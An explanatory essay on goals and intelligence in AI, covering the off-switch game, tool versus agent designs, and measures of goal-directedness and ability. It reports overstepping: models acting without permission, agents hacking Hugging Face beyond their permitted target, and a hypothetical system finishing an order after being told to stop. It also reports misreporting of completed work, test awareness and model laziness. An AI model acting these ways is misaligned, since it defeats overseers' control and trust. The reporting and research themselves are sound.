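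Russell wants machines to be *beneficial*, meaning that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives. He thinks no one should want to build a machine that pursues its own objectives, though he does not deny that such a machine could be intelligent. He is therefore changing the aim of the field more than the definition of intelligence. In his proposed design, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do.

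The uncertainty is supposed to make the machine accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, shows how this could work. In an invented example, a household robot finds a pile of papers on the floor. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner, and a 20 per cent chance that they matter, in which case throwing them out is worth −20 to her.

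- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- If it lets her decide, and she knows which papers matter, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she stops it whenever it is wrong.
- If she gives the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, letting her decide is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 3.2, which is less than acting at once.

The robot therefore defers to a well-informed owner even though no one programmed it to obey. It has a goal throughout, so it is a counterexample to the idea that a machine with goals must resist correction. But it no longer has a reason to defer if it becomes certain about the papers, or if it decides that the owner is a poor judge of her own interests. Russell's "our" also raises a problem, because a machine that serves both a landlord and a tenant has to decide whose objectives count when the two disagree.

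### Four designs and a pharmacist who says stop

Each view of goals suggests a different kind of machine. Suppose a hospital wants a system to keep its pharmacy stocked, and halfway through a large order, a pharmacist tells the system to stop.

In the first design, users supply all the goals. Steunebrink and colleagues illustrate "work on command" with a factory system that has to stop assembling one product immediately, accept a specification for another along with a few new tools, and avoid certain defects and waste. It should respond to changes at any time, reuse what it learned on earlier jobs and rework its plans. They define the generality of a system's intelligence as the degree to which it can do this, and call the result "AI as tool" as opposed to "AI as organism". In the pharmacy, such a system would drop the order. By their definition, a system that refused would be less generally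 intelligent. The hospital could therefore test for compliance before buying, although the definition does not ensure that any particular machine will comply. Users still have to give sensible commands, since a manager who asked only for lower costs could end up with empty shelves.

Steunebrink and colleagues also argue that deep learning cannot produce such a system, because a trained network's weights stay fixed once it is in use. This now looks too strong, since language-model agents can accept new instructions mid-task without any change to their weights. In the experiments on goal drift, however, agents did not always follow such instructions faithfully.

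In the second design, the part that does most of the thinking has no goals. Its supporters compare a pretrained language model to a forklift, which supplies strength but needs a driver. The driver is a much smaller component, such as a prompt or further training, that directs the model towards a goal. One calculation from when chatbots first became popular found that pretraining made up more than 99.9 per cent of a model's training. If intelligence comes from pretraining, developers need to give good goals only to the small remainder. A malicious agent would also have no automatic advantage, because everyone else could use the same model. In the pharmacy, the driver would have to follow the pharmacist's instructions, while the underlying model would have no goal of its own for the order.

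The comparison probably understates how far the two parts mix. Further training usually adjusts the same parameters that pretraining set, so there may be no separate driver to inspect. Developers have also come to rely much more on training by reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, lists reinforcement learning among the company's "big bets", beside pretraining and alignment. The share of training a stage takes up is a poor guide to how much it matters, just as learning which side of the road to drive on takes a minute but matters a good deal.

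Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to keep goals out of the whole system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with several co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would form theories that explain the data, the other would use those theories to answer questions, and both would state how uncertain they are. The system would be designed to understand the world, not to act in it or to imitate or please people. It would score low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it does not act. It fits the first clause of McCarthy's 1983 definition, about having a good understanding of one's circumstances, much better than the second, about deciding what to do.

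A Scientist AI could check a system that orders drugs, though it would not order them itself. Bengio suggests using it as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. With a limit of 1 per cent, it would block an order with a 4 per cent chance of harming a patient. It would also have to track the combined risk of an agent's actions. If an agent takes 200 actions, each with an independent 0.9 per cent chance of causing harm, every action passes, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 84 per cent.

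People could also turn a Scientist AI into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. Armstrong imagines an extreme case in which an all-knowing adviser outside the universe guides an obedient agent inside it. Even if the adviser had no goals, the pair would be what he calls an "ultimate agent". Removing goals from one component makes that component safer, but the system people build around it may still be unsafe.

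The last design manages goals of its own, as NARS and AERA do in different ways. It is the most useful of the four when nobody can foresee what the job will involve. If a supplier goes bankrupt overnight, the system could form the goal of finding another before the pharmacist arrives. A request to stop is more complicated, because a system like NARS would weigh it against its other goals. It might conclude that patients need the drugs and finish the order. Sometimes it would be right, which makes the design attractive but also hard to trust.

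### Will agents beat tools?

A designer who prefers one of the safer options may still lose to a competitor who does not. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building advanced AI as a tool like Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, which is slow and expensive. Branwen also expected agents to be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own actions can choose what to learn from. For example, a program that picks each experiment will learn more from a hundred experiments than one that receives a hundred at random.

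People who think of pretrained models as forklifts accept the first half of this reply but reject the second. They argue that an agent may be more useful than a tool without being more intelligent, if both get their intelligence from the same pretrained model. The obvious difficulty is self-play, since programs for chess and Go first learned by predicting human moves and then became much better by learning from games against themselves. Supporters of the forklift view answer that a language model could do something similar without acquiring goals, for example by writing scientific papers, reviewing them and learning from the ones that pass review. They admit that a model whose outputs shape its own later training might turn out differently.

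Their answer is reasonable about what intelligence is, but it does much less to show that tools will be enough in practice, because companies buy systems for their usefulness. If agents are more useful than tools, someone will build them and hospitals will use them, even if the model inside has no goals.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that had become better at finishing work but worse at staying within its instructions. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, as a system for complex tasks without human assistance. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that it fell short in tests of whether a system follows human intent. It went ahead without asking users for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe, a problem OpenAI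 calls "scope authorization". It also deceived users more than its predecessor had, sometimes by misreporting what it had or had not done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carried the Journal's report, the model was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models at completing difficult tasks from end to end. It had also improved on "model laziness", which Jain contrasted with continuing to pursue a task when it "hits friction". She described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. The argument about long tasks predicts something similar, since a refusal and a broken web form are both friction. But Jain did not say that training for persistence had caused the problem.

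OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, is evidence against any simple link between ability and overstepping. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time. Astra, a more capable model, never did. These are the company's own figures from a product announcement, and they cover a single test. Still, ability seems to have risen twice in a row while overstepping first fell and then rose. This fits Armstrong's view that we can infer very little about an agent's aims from its high intelligence.

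Whether GPT-6.1 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor depends on the definition. If intelligence is the ability to achieve the goals that users set, it probably was. If intelligence is "work on command", the answer is less clear, because respecting constraints is part of the work. Thórisson's amended definition requires that a system can take on constraints from somebody else, and the model may well have had that ability but failed to use it reliably. The reports also don't show that the model had goals of its own, because a system can violate constraints while still pursuing a user's goal.

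OpenAI released a successor on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. That safeguard works whatever the models are trying to do. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly when working as agents. They were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, so OpenAI had not fully solved honesty. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that stays within scope because it has noticed the test may behave differently in a pharmacy. Thezvi takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

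## Measuring goal-directedness apart from ability, 2018 to 2026

A model that leaves a job half finished may lack the skill to finish it, or may have the skill and not use it. Only the second is a lack of goal-directedness. If researchers can measure skill and goal-directedness separately, and find systems with a lot of one and little of the other, that is a reason not to define either in terms of the other. It would not settle what intelligence is, because a definition can include things that are measured separately, as "fitness" may include both strength and stamina. But anyone who wanted both skill and goal-directedness in the definition of intelligence would then have to argue for each.

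Researchers still often combine goal-directedness and ability. *Defining AI Agents* treats goal-directed behaviour as an agent's ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. An agent that tried as hard as it could but failed would do badly by this standard.

### What a measure should respect

By 2021 the literature on goal-directedness, much of it by AI safety researchers, had suggested five tests for any definition of the term.

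- Not every utility function can count as a goal, or even Shah's twitching robot would be goal-directed.
- Explaining a system by its goals should predict its behaviour better, or more cheaply, than explaining it by its mechanism. This advantage should grow with goal-directedness.
- A more goal-directed system should adapt better to changes in its surroundings. A commuter who drives to the old office after the firm has moved is acting from habit.
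- A more goal-directed system should consider consequences further into the future. Mainly safety researchers ask for this, and psychologists will call an animal goal-directed even if it looks only a few seconds ahead.
- Success should matter only up to a minimum, since nobody can recognise the goal of a system that gets nowhere. Efficiency, meaning how directly the system moves towards its goal, should increase with goal-directedness.

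Success is a poor measure of goal-directedness because it also depends on ability. A weak chess player may want to win as much as a grandmaster does. Measuring efficiency doesn't fully solve the problem, because efficiency is partly an ability too. If the weak player needs sixty moves to finish a game that the grandmaster would finish in thirty, the extra moves probably don't reflect a weaker desire to win. Some designs also give up efficiency on purpose. A "quantilizer" picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its possible actions instead of taking the best one. Its designers hope that it will reach its goal without extreme side effects.

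Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already given the comparison between goals and mechanisms a mathematical form. They considered two ways of explaining how an object moves around a small grid. A "device" follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an "agent" optimises some function, with occasional random slips. Simpler explanations get more weight. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

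P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent explanations gave to the object's path, and M_device is the same average for the device explanations. If M_agent were 0.03 and M_device were 0.01, the object would have a 0.75 probability of being an agent. The method classifies an object that runs in circles as a device, because a short rule describes its path, and one that heads straight for a particular zone as an agent. It would presumably classify the twitching robot as a device, since a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches takes about as long to write down as the twitches themselves.

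The simplicity of an explanation depends on the reference machine, as it does in Legg and Hutter's formula, so Orseau and colleagues describe the result as a subjective probability. It also measures how confident an observer is that something is an agent, not how strongly goal-directed it is. An observer who had watched a half-hearted agent for a year might be surer that it was an agent than one who had watched a determined agent for a minute.

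### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better an observer can predict the system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, and cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and the utility is 1 if the mouse gets it and −1 if not.

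1. For each possible level of success, the observer finds the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a set of cheese-seekers of every level of competence, and assumes nothing else about them. Here, each policy is simply to go towards the cheese with some fixed probability.
2. From this set, the observer chooses the policy that best predicts what the mouse does. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, this is the policy with a probability of 0.9.
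3. The observer averages the logarithm of the probability that this policy gave to each of the mouse's moves, and subtracts the same average for a coin toss.

For this mouse, the sum is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693, or about 0.37 nats. A nat is a unit of information, like a bit but based on natural logarithms. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the scores for mice that succeed 80 and 100 per cent of the time, and the same formula gives the other scores.

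| Mouse | Goes towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always seeks the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Usually seeks it | 90% | 0.37 |
| Seeks it a little less often | 80% | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 |
| Always turns left | 50% | 0 |
| Usually avoids the cheese | 10% | 0.37 |

A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict what it does. A mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as one that seeks it, because reliable avoidance isn't accidental either. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could distinguish avoiding from seeking.

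Whether MEG separates goal-directedness from ability depends on how the observer models the situation. Suppose a mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but a cold makes its sense of smell right only 60 per cent of the time. An observer who records only where the cheese is and which way the mouse goes will give the mouse a score of 0.02 nats. An observer who also includes the smell in the model, and measures how the mouse responds to it, will give the full 0.69. MEG can therefore allow for a handicap that the observer knows about and places outside the decision, but not for poor judgement in the decision itself.

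One of the paper's experiments has the same difficulty. An agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without going over a cliff, while a simulated wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. MacDermott and colleagues took an optimal policy for this task and made it act at random between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. MEG fell towards zero as the random actions increased, but the behaviour alone could not show whether the agent was making more mistakes or pursuing the goal less.

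In another experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's score for reaching the goal fell, because more policies would now get there by luck. This fits their description of MEG as a measure of evidence for goal-directedness, but it means a system could be fully dedicated to an easy goal and still score low. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 nats for ten decisions like the mouse's, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

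If nobody knows the goal, the observer can try a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. The class needs limits, because otherwise any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text.

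### Skills that models have and do not use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, thought that earlier measures, including MEG, which Tom Everitt had helped to develop, failed to isolate goal-directedness from capability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their score compares three levels of performance:

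GD = (actual − random) / (full use of capabilities − random)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its skills allow, and 0 means it did only as well as chance. Unlike MEG, this score is negative when the model does worse than chance.

Suppose two models each have to build the tallest tower they can from two blocks, and that randomly chosen blocks give a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Model A is good at measuring blocks and could average 17 centimetres, but it averages only 16.2. It gains 1.2 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so it scores 0.6. Model B is bad at measuring and could average only 16 centimetres, but it reaches that average, so it scores 1. Model B is more goal-directed by this measure, even though model A builds taller towers.

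Everitt and colleagues measured what a model could do by testing its skills one at a time. In one test, the model only had to find the height of a single block. Each measurement contained a random error, but the model could measure as many times as it liked and average the results. The researchers recorded how far off its final answers were, then simulated the two-block task 10,000 times to see what towers a model with errors of that size would build.

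Other tasks required more skills. In one, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers step by step. Each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. The hardest task combined all this with measuring the blocks. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

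Most of the models did not fully use their skills. They all measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. OpenAI's phrase "model laziness" would describe this behavior well.

The scores also differed from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers to a given specification almost perfectly. When they also had to work out what to build, they did no better than the other models, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same task but scored very high because they did about as well as expected from their separate skills. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score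 reflects something about the model and not just the task.

Another possible explanation is that models often get worse as a conversation grows longer, whatever the task. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the separate steps in one long conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Combining skills may also be a skill in itself. The models nearly always described a sensible approach, but on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A model that stops measuring too soon may also have misjudged how much the errors matter, though Gemini 1.5 Pro, at least, seems to have understood that they did.

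Encouragement is a more direct test, because it should change effort without teaching the model anything. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its two-block towers, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring skill allowed. The gap may partly come from a competing goal of keeping answers short, which developers often train models to do. In that case, the model is less directed towards the goal in its instructions, but not less goal-directed in general.

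This is fairly good evidence that goal-directedness and ability are different properties of language models. Leaving building skill unused would count against GPT-4o's intelligence if intelligence is defined as achieving goals, but not if it is defined as ability. But the evidence comes from one toy world, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. The models tested were also current in early 2025, and the researchers left out models trained to reason at length before answering because these often invented the environment's replies.

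The two measurements also depend on each other. Calculating the goal-directedness score requires measuring the model's skills first, and a skill test works only if the model uses its full ability. A model that used as little of its ability in the single-skill tests as in the larger task would appear unskilled and fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues therefore have to assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones.

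### Looking inside the network

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. They compare two procedures for generating a policy. The first picks a reward function at random and finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it, while the second picks a policy at random. They measure a policy's goal-directedness by the ratio of the first procedure's probability of producing it to the second's. To estimate this ratio, they trained a classifier to guess which procedure had produced a given policy. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to the first procedure, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

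In small simulated worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue to goal-directedness was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies made for a reward did this less often and tended to keep more states within reach. Xu and Rivera also used a stricter version in which only a few states carry any reward, so a good policy has to account for rewards many steps ahead.

Language models have no such list of states, so as a substitute the researchers further trained copies of Meta's Llama 2 on mathematics problems. For some copies the training corrected every token prediction, and for others it corrected only one random token in each sequence, which was meant to resemble a rare reward. A classifier that read the networks' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds, even in copies trained on a different set of problems. It placed copies corrected on ten tokens between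 the two.

Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The classifier clearly detected something about how the models had learned, but it is doubtful that this was goal-directedness. A model that receives a correction on one token in a hundred is still learning to predict the next token, and nothing in its training requires it to plan further ahead. Engineers could probably train a classifier to recognise many other details of a model's training that are unrelated to goals.

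### Can anyone measure it objectively?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen think that no method of this kind can be objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they raise several problems for measures based on behaviour.

- If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other, so an observer cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that does not.
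- If a black hole takes the place of the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, every policy is optimal and random behaviour looks like pursuit.
- A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, an end to its hunger, or to keep the cheese from somebody else.
- If two mice compete, each has to consider what the other will do. When one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a bad nose. The calculations soon become too large to carry out.

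The missing cheese and the black hole are minor problems for MEG. MEG is zero when a system's actions make no difference to the outcome, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not show a lack of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measuring capability first, as Everitt and colleagues do, might also help with such cases. The question of what the mouse wants is more serious, because the mouse's score may change with the answer. The competing mice are a problem for measuring AI systems that deal with people or with each other. In the bluff, goals and ability are particularly easy to confuse.

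Methods that examine a system's internals also have problems. A classifier trained on one system may not work on another, because the two may pursue the same goal by entirely different mechanisms. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a useful warning about reading goals from weights, but giving each network a few examples of both tasks and checking which it sorted correctly would probably have revealed the answer. The experiment therefore shows only that one method failed to find the difference.

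A MEG score can be informative even if it describes only the fit between a system and an observer's model, because the observer must state both the model and the utility function. Ability scores also depend on an observer's choice of tasks, so this dependence is no reason to merge goal-directedness with ability.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead to observe many agents interacting in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence. Their method avoids guessing at inner goals, but they acknowledge that a simulation may stop being relevant as people find new uses for the agents.

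Interventions could narrow down what a system is pursuing. For example, an experimenter could feed the mouse before releasing it. If it still runs to the cheese, it was probably not trying to end its hunger. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes using interventions to test whether a system merely appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. A marble released anywhere in a bowl returns to the bottom, but it stores no target, and an experimenter can change where it settles only by reshaping or tilting the bowl. A thermostat stores its target in the position of its dial, so an experimenter can change the target without altering the mechanism.

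Under such tests, Sutton's thermostat would count as having a goal from the repairer's point of view as well as the homeowner's. But the tests are a poor measure of ability, because the dial may work even when the heating system is broken.

### Measuring ability when nobody knows the goal

Researchers have also tried to measure what an agent can do without first specifying its goals. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough to define agency, and suggest tracking it by "empowerment", which is how much an agent's choice of action influences what it expects to observe next. An agent choosing between turning left and turning right has one bit of empowerment if the turns reliably lead to different rooms, and none if both lead to the same room. Empowerment does not depend on which room the agent prefers, but it measures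 only the agent's options, not how well the agent uses them.

A 2025 proposal would measure an agent's intelligence without knowing its goal. The motivation is that fixed standards, such as Legg and Hutter's reward, can underrate an agent that pursues a different goal. A machine that skilfully fills the world with paperclips may be intelligent even if it makes no staples. Omohundro's argument implies that machines with either goal would seek energy and resources. The proposal therefore calls an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve such widely useful aims. Researchers could then compare equally intelligent agents to see what else distinguishes them, which might be something like their goals.

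This works reasonably well for paperclips and staples but not for every pair of goals. An agent that seeks immediate results has little reason to build up resources, so it scores lower than a patient agent with the same skills. An agent whose goal is to shut itself down as soon as possible scores lower still. The measure also suits long projects better than single questions, because a system gathers no resources by answering one very hard question. An agent that keeps within a small budget at its owner's request may score below one that ignores the limit. The idle language model would score zero, regardless of what it could do if given a task.

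## What tests of intelligence measure, 2019 to 2026

The same test scores can rank two systems in opposite orders, depending on how the tester defines intelligence.

Suppose a delivery company tests two programs that plan routes for its vans, and scores each day's plan out of 100. Program X leads on success because it scores 90 every day. Program Y leads on learning because its score climbs from 20 to 60 over ten days, a gain of about four points a day.

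| Definition of intelligence | What a tester would measure | What the ten sessions show |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in many environments | Success across many tasks | X leads on this task, though other tasks might change that |
| Wang: adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | How fast success rises with experience | Y leads |
| Chollet: acquiring skills efficiently | Skill gained, relative to prior knowledge and practice | Nothing certain, because nobody recorded what X and Y knew at the start |
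| Thórisson: adapting under constraints that anyone can add | Performance after a new constraint or goal | Nothing yet |

The company could run Thórisson's kind of test in an eleventh session by banning vans at lunchtime from streets with schools. The first ten sessions don't show whether X would have no way of taking in the ban or would adjust at once while Y went back to 20.

### Skill bought with practice

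François Chollet set out his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His complaint about scoring skill alone is that developers can buy skill, either by building knowledge into a system or by giving it enormous amounts of practice. He therefore scores how much skill a system gets for what it started with and what it was shown. Leaving out some weights, the core of his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

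- GD is generalisation difficulty, the extent to which the task demands more than the practice examples cover.
- P stands for priors, the relevant information that the system has before it starts.
- E is experience, the relevant information that it picks up in practice.

The formula compares systems that reach the same level of skill. Suppose Asha and Ben learn a new card game equally well, and GD is 0.6 for both. Asha has hardly ever played cards, so her P is 0.1. She needs practice worth 0.2, so her score is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. Ben has played dozens of similar games, so his P is 0.5. He needs only half as much practice as Asha, worth 0.1, but his score is lower, at 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.

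Chollet proposed the same idea in his 2020 commentary on Wang's paper. His definition is close to Wang's, since both put learning ahead of skill, but Chollet's includes a way to measure intelligence. It also includes a standard of success for each task, because "the same level of skill" is undefined without one. The tester sets this standard, and the formula doesn't require the learner to want anything.

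Nobody can calculate the prior knowledge (P) of a person or a language model, so Chollet's tests try to hold it constant. In ARC-AGI-1, his 2019 puzzle set, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles draw on things nearly everyone knows, for example that objects persist and shapes can rotate. Each puzzle is unique, which was meant to make memorising useless.

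That protection weakened. The test files store each colour as a number. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had neither mentioned ARC-AGI nor explained the numbers. The Foundation concludes that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. A high score then looks more like Ben's than Asha's, though we can't tell which it is from the score alone.

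### A score and its rate of change

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, defines skill as S(t), a system's problem-solving ability at time t. He argues that intelligence is much closer to S′(t), the rate at which that ability is changing.

- In an ordinary program, S stays constant and S′ is zero. X behaves like this.
- In machine learning as researchers usually practise it, S rises during training and then levels off, so S′ falls to zero.
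- In an adaptive system such as NARS, S never settles, and S′ stays roughly constant because the mechanism for learning is part of the design.

He also considers a machine whose S and S′ both keep rising, which some writers call superintelligence, and doesn't think it realistic.

Y could belong to either of the last two groups, and ten sessions are too few to tell which. If it gains four points a session, it would overtake X in the eighth additional session, but it might equally level off at 65.

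Wang finds support in the original intelligence quotient, which divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. The quotient was therefore a rate, roughly the amount learned per year of life. He thinks a single test works fairly well for people because they start out with similar abilities, so whoever knows more at a given age has probably learned faster. Computers can start with any level of ability, so X's score of 90 might result from a year of learning or a weekend of programming.

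The distinction is a good one, but S′ misses some of what Wang means by adaptation. If the city changed its one-way streets every week, a program that kept scoring 70 by relearning the map would have an S′ of zero, just like X. Freezing a copy of the program would reveal the difference, because the copy's score would fall, but nobody could tell from the original's score alone. S′ must also fall eventually, since nobody can gain four points a session forever on a test marked out of 100, yet a driver who has mastered the city hasn't become less intelligent. Wang would presumably say that S should cover an open-ended range of tasks, so that there is always something left to learn. That makes sense in theory, but it would make S about as hard to measure as Legg and Hutter's sum over all environments.

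Rates also depend on the scale. If the company decided that the last few points were the hardest to earn and stretched the top of the scale, a program that went from 85 to 90 might have gained more than Y did. Wang recognizes that intelligence may have no natural unit, and he treats comparison as more basic than measurement. The closest thing to a machine IQ he would accept is a rank, such as "ahead of 70 per cent of the systems compared so far", which would change as new systems arrived.

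### Finished jobs and profiles of ability

The research organisation METR publishes one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the time horizon, which fits the goal-based definitions best. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model has a 50% success rate. A model that finishes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half the two-hour tasks and hardly any of the day-long tasks has a horizon of two hours, however long the model itself takes.

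METR states each task, so the model never has to decide what is worth doing. It does have to produce derived goals, such as getting a broken test to run, and longer tasks probably require more of them. But a model that remembers the procedure from its training data gets the same credit as one that works it out.

Each point on the upward line in METR's charts is a different model, so the line shows developers getting better at building and training models. Wang's S′ is the rate at which one system improves through its own experience, so the line doesn't measure that either. He says a design can deserve credit for greater intelligence, but gains from extra training or education should not count.

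*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores a system on ten equally weighted abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reading and writing, mathematics, working memory and speed. This is what Wang calls definition by cognitive function. None of the ten is the ability to form or change goals, though the reasoning ability includes planning.

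A profile at least shows gaps that an average would hide. GPT-5 did well in mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Of the abilities on the list, memory storage is the most essential to Wang's definition, but it accounts for a tenth of the score.

Surveys of agent tests also distinguish learning from goals. *Defining AI Agents* lists them as two of five separate dimensions of being an agent. A tester who accepts that list would need to measure how well an agent learns separately from how well it forms and keeps to objectives.

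### A game that nobody explains

In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the agent has to find out what the task is, so the test looks at first like an exception to this pattern. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report published shortly before the release, listed "goal acquisition" among the new abilities its games would require.

The test consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on a cell. The games contain no text, and the designers avoided familiar symbols such as pictures of keys or green for "go". The player has to find out what the actions and objects do and what finishes the level.

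*ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" as one of four abilities its games test, along with exploration, modelling, and planning and execution. It describes goal-setting as identifying desirable future states without instructions, guided partly by the agent's "own intrinsic drive", and stresses that the agent is never told the objective.

However, the same paper prints the prompt that every model received, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The agent therefore has a top-level goal from the start, but no description of winning. The designers also help it work out what winning involves. They made the first level of each game deliberately easy to show newcomers how the game works, and in one game an agent pressing buttons at random has a 1 in 355 chance of finishing that level. A player that has finished a level has seen an example of winning. By September, ARC Prize was describing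 goal-setting more modestly, as identifying target states "with only sparse rewards", and no longer mentioned an intrinsic drive.

The Foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a fairly good human first-timer needed by the number the agent needed, and squaring the result. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25 per cent for the level, and taking ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels with weights of 1 to 5, and an agent matches the human on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and gets stuck on level 4. It has finished three of the five levels, but its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15 per cent.

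*ARC Prize 2025* equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. This is roughly right if the players start with equally little knowledge, because most of the extra moves are then spent learning. In Chollet's terms, the score penalizes experience (E) and relies on the novelty of the games to keep priors (P) low. An agent with extensive priors could finish quickly while learning almost nothing.

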